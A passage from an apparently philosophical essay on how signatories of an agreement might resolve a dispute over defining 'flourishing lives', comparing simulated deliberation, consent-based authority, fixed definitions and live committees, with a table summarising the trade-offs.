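Whether there is a fact about which interpretation is correct affects what the signatories should do. If there is, and the runs are a fair guide to how likely each interpretation is to be correct, spending the whole reserve according to y has a 61% chance of being correct. Dividing the money 61 to 39 would spend an expected 52% of it correctly (0.61² + 0.39²), so y is the better choice. If there is no fact, this reason for choosing y disappears, and dividing the reserve may be fairer.

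The participants can't use the same definition to answer the question. If each of them believes y is right if and only if they would choose it after enough reflection, they still have to choose once they have reflected. Carlsmith describes an agent with full information who keeps asking what it would decide with full information and never reaches a decision. Participants have to argue directly about felt experience and preferences, even if their conclusion will later count as correct because they reached it.

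A verdict's authority can also come from consent. Two companies that appoint an arbitrator must usually accept the award, although another arbitrator might have decided differently. Similarly, if C agreed to be bound by a particular simulation, its verdict binds C whether or not every other simulation would have reached the same verdict. This contradicts C's first premise, because the verdict binds C even if it isn't what C would conclude in some ideal sense.

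However, C could fairly withdraw consent if the designer had known how strongly discussion favoured y and kept it quiet, or had departed from the agreed procedure. Successors who inherit the agreement never consented in person, and neither did any software that can feel. If y or z is morally correct, an agreement among A, B and C can't cancel what they owe such software. Consent also does little to justify coherent extrapolated volition, since most of humankind has never agreed to be bound by it. The same goes for Christiano's proposal if it is meant to govern people other than the person modelled.

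### Fixed definitions and live deliberation

Signatories who reject simulated deliberation still have to rely on some other procedure. They could write a definition of "flourishing lives" into the agreement or leave later disputes to living people, but both methods also have arbitrary features.

| Method | When procedure affects the result | Can signatories see the result before they commit? | Can later people correct it? |
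|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | During the drafting | Yes | Only by amending the agreement |
| Live deliberation | At every meeting | No | Yes, unless the effects are irreversible |
| Simulated deliberation | When the designer sets it up and runs it | Only if the designer runs it first | Only if the agreement allows it |

If A, B and C chose a definition by voting on two options at a time, the agenda would again decide the result, and people reading the definition centuries later might not know that the agenda had mattered. But the signatories would know what they were signing and would not have to trust anyone's model of them. Unforeseen cases would remain a problem. For example, if the definition covered only biological humans, someone would have to decide whether it still covered a person who had replaced half their brain with electronics.

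The effects of order, framing and social pressure described in earlier sections also apply to living people, who get tired, die and have careers to protect as well. Their great advantage is that they can see what happens after a decision and change their minds. If they exclude a new kind of software and later find that it suffers as a result, they can include it. But revising a decision doesn't return them to a neutral starting point. They can't recover money already spent, officials who benefit from the old decision may defend it, and later generations may stop caring about what the signatories wanted.

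Unlike a simulation, a live committee can't be rerun. If the signatories rejected the simulation because discussion and isolation gave different verdicts, and then gave the question to a committee, they could no longer measure the dependence on procedure, and they would not have reduced it.

They could combine the two by giving the simulation's verdict and reasons to a living body that may accept, reject or later revise the verdict. As with a right of correction, the living body might reject good conclusions that it couldn't understand. Forethought compares the difficulty of explaining the results of long reflection to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Before deciding, the body could spend a small part of the reserve according to y and see what happened, unless the agreement required it to commit the whole reserve at once.
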